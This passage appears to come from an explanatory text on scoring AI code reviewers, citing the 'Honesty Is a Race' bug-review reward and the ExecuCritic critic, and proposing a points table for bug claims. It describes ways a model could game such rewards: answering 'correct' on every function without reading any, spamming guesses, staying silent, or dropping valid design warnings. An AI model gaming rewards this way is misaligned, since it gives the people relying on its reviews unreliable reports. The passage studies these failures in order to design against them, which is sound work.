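Code allows a stricter test because the checker can run it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a reward for reviewing short Python functions, half of which contain a planted bug. The model can supply an input, which earns *r* if the function and the reference solution give different results and nothing if they don't. Or it can answer "correct", which earns 0.3 whether or not the function has a bug. Supplying an input has the higher expected reward when its chance of exposing a bug exceeds 0.3/*r*. With *r* = 0.9, that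 is one third, the same threshold as in the cost example. The fixed reward discourages wild guesses, but it also lets a model earn 0.3 on every function without reading any of them.

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, guard against a bad critic in another way: they train a code writer with test results and add the critic's scores only to the extent that they rank programs in the same order as the tests. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the average on six benchmarks from 44.9% to 48.3%. The critic learns to predict the type of failure, such as a timeout or a failed assertion, so a high score doesn't mean the critic can explain the bug.

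The cost formula can itself serve as a scoring rule that resists these tricks. With the earlier costs of 60, 10 and 15 minutes, the points would be:

| Result for a claim | Points |
|---|---|
| Confirmed, and the first to report the problem | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Confirmed, but a repeat | −10 |
| Undecided | −10 |
| Refuted | −10 − 15 = −25 |

Claim 1 about the merge function earns 50 points. A list of ten guesses, one right and nine refuted, loses 175. A vague warning or an unexplained "this is buggy" loses 10. A new claim that the reference can settle is worth making if it is more than one-third likely to be true.

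This rule also has drawbacks. It deducts 10 points for a correct warning about design that no reference can confirm, so a model trained on it would learn to stop giving such warnings. A model whose early claims mostly fail might also learn to say nothing, which scores zero. Deducting points for each known bug the model misses would discourage silence, but if the deduction is too large, the model could again score higher by guessing.
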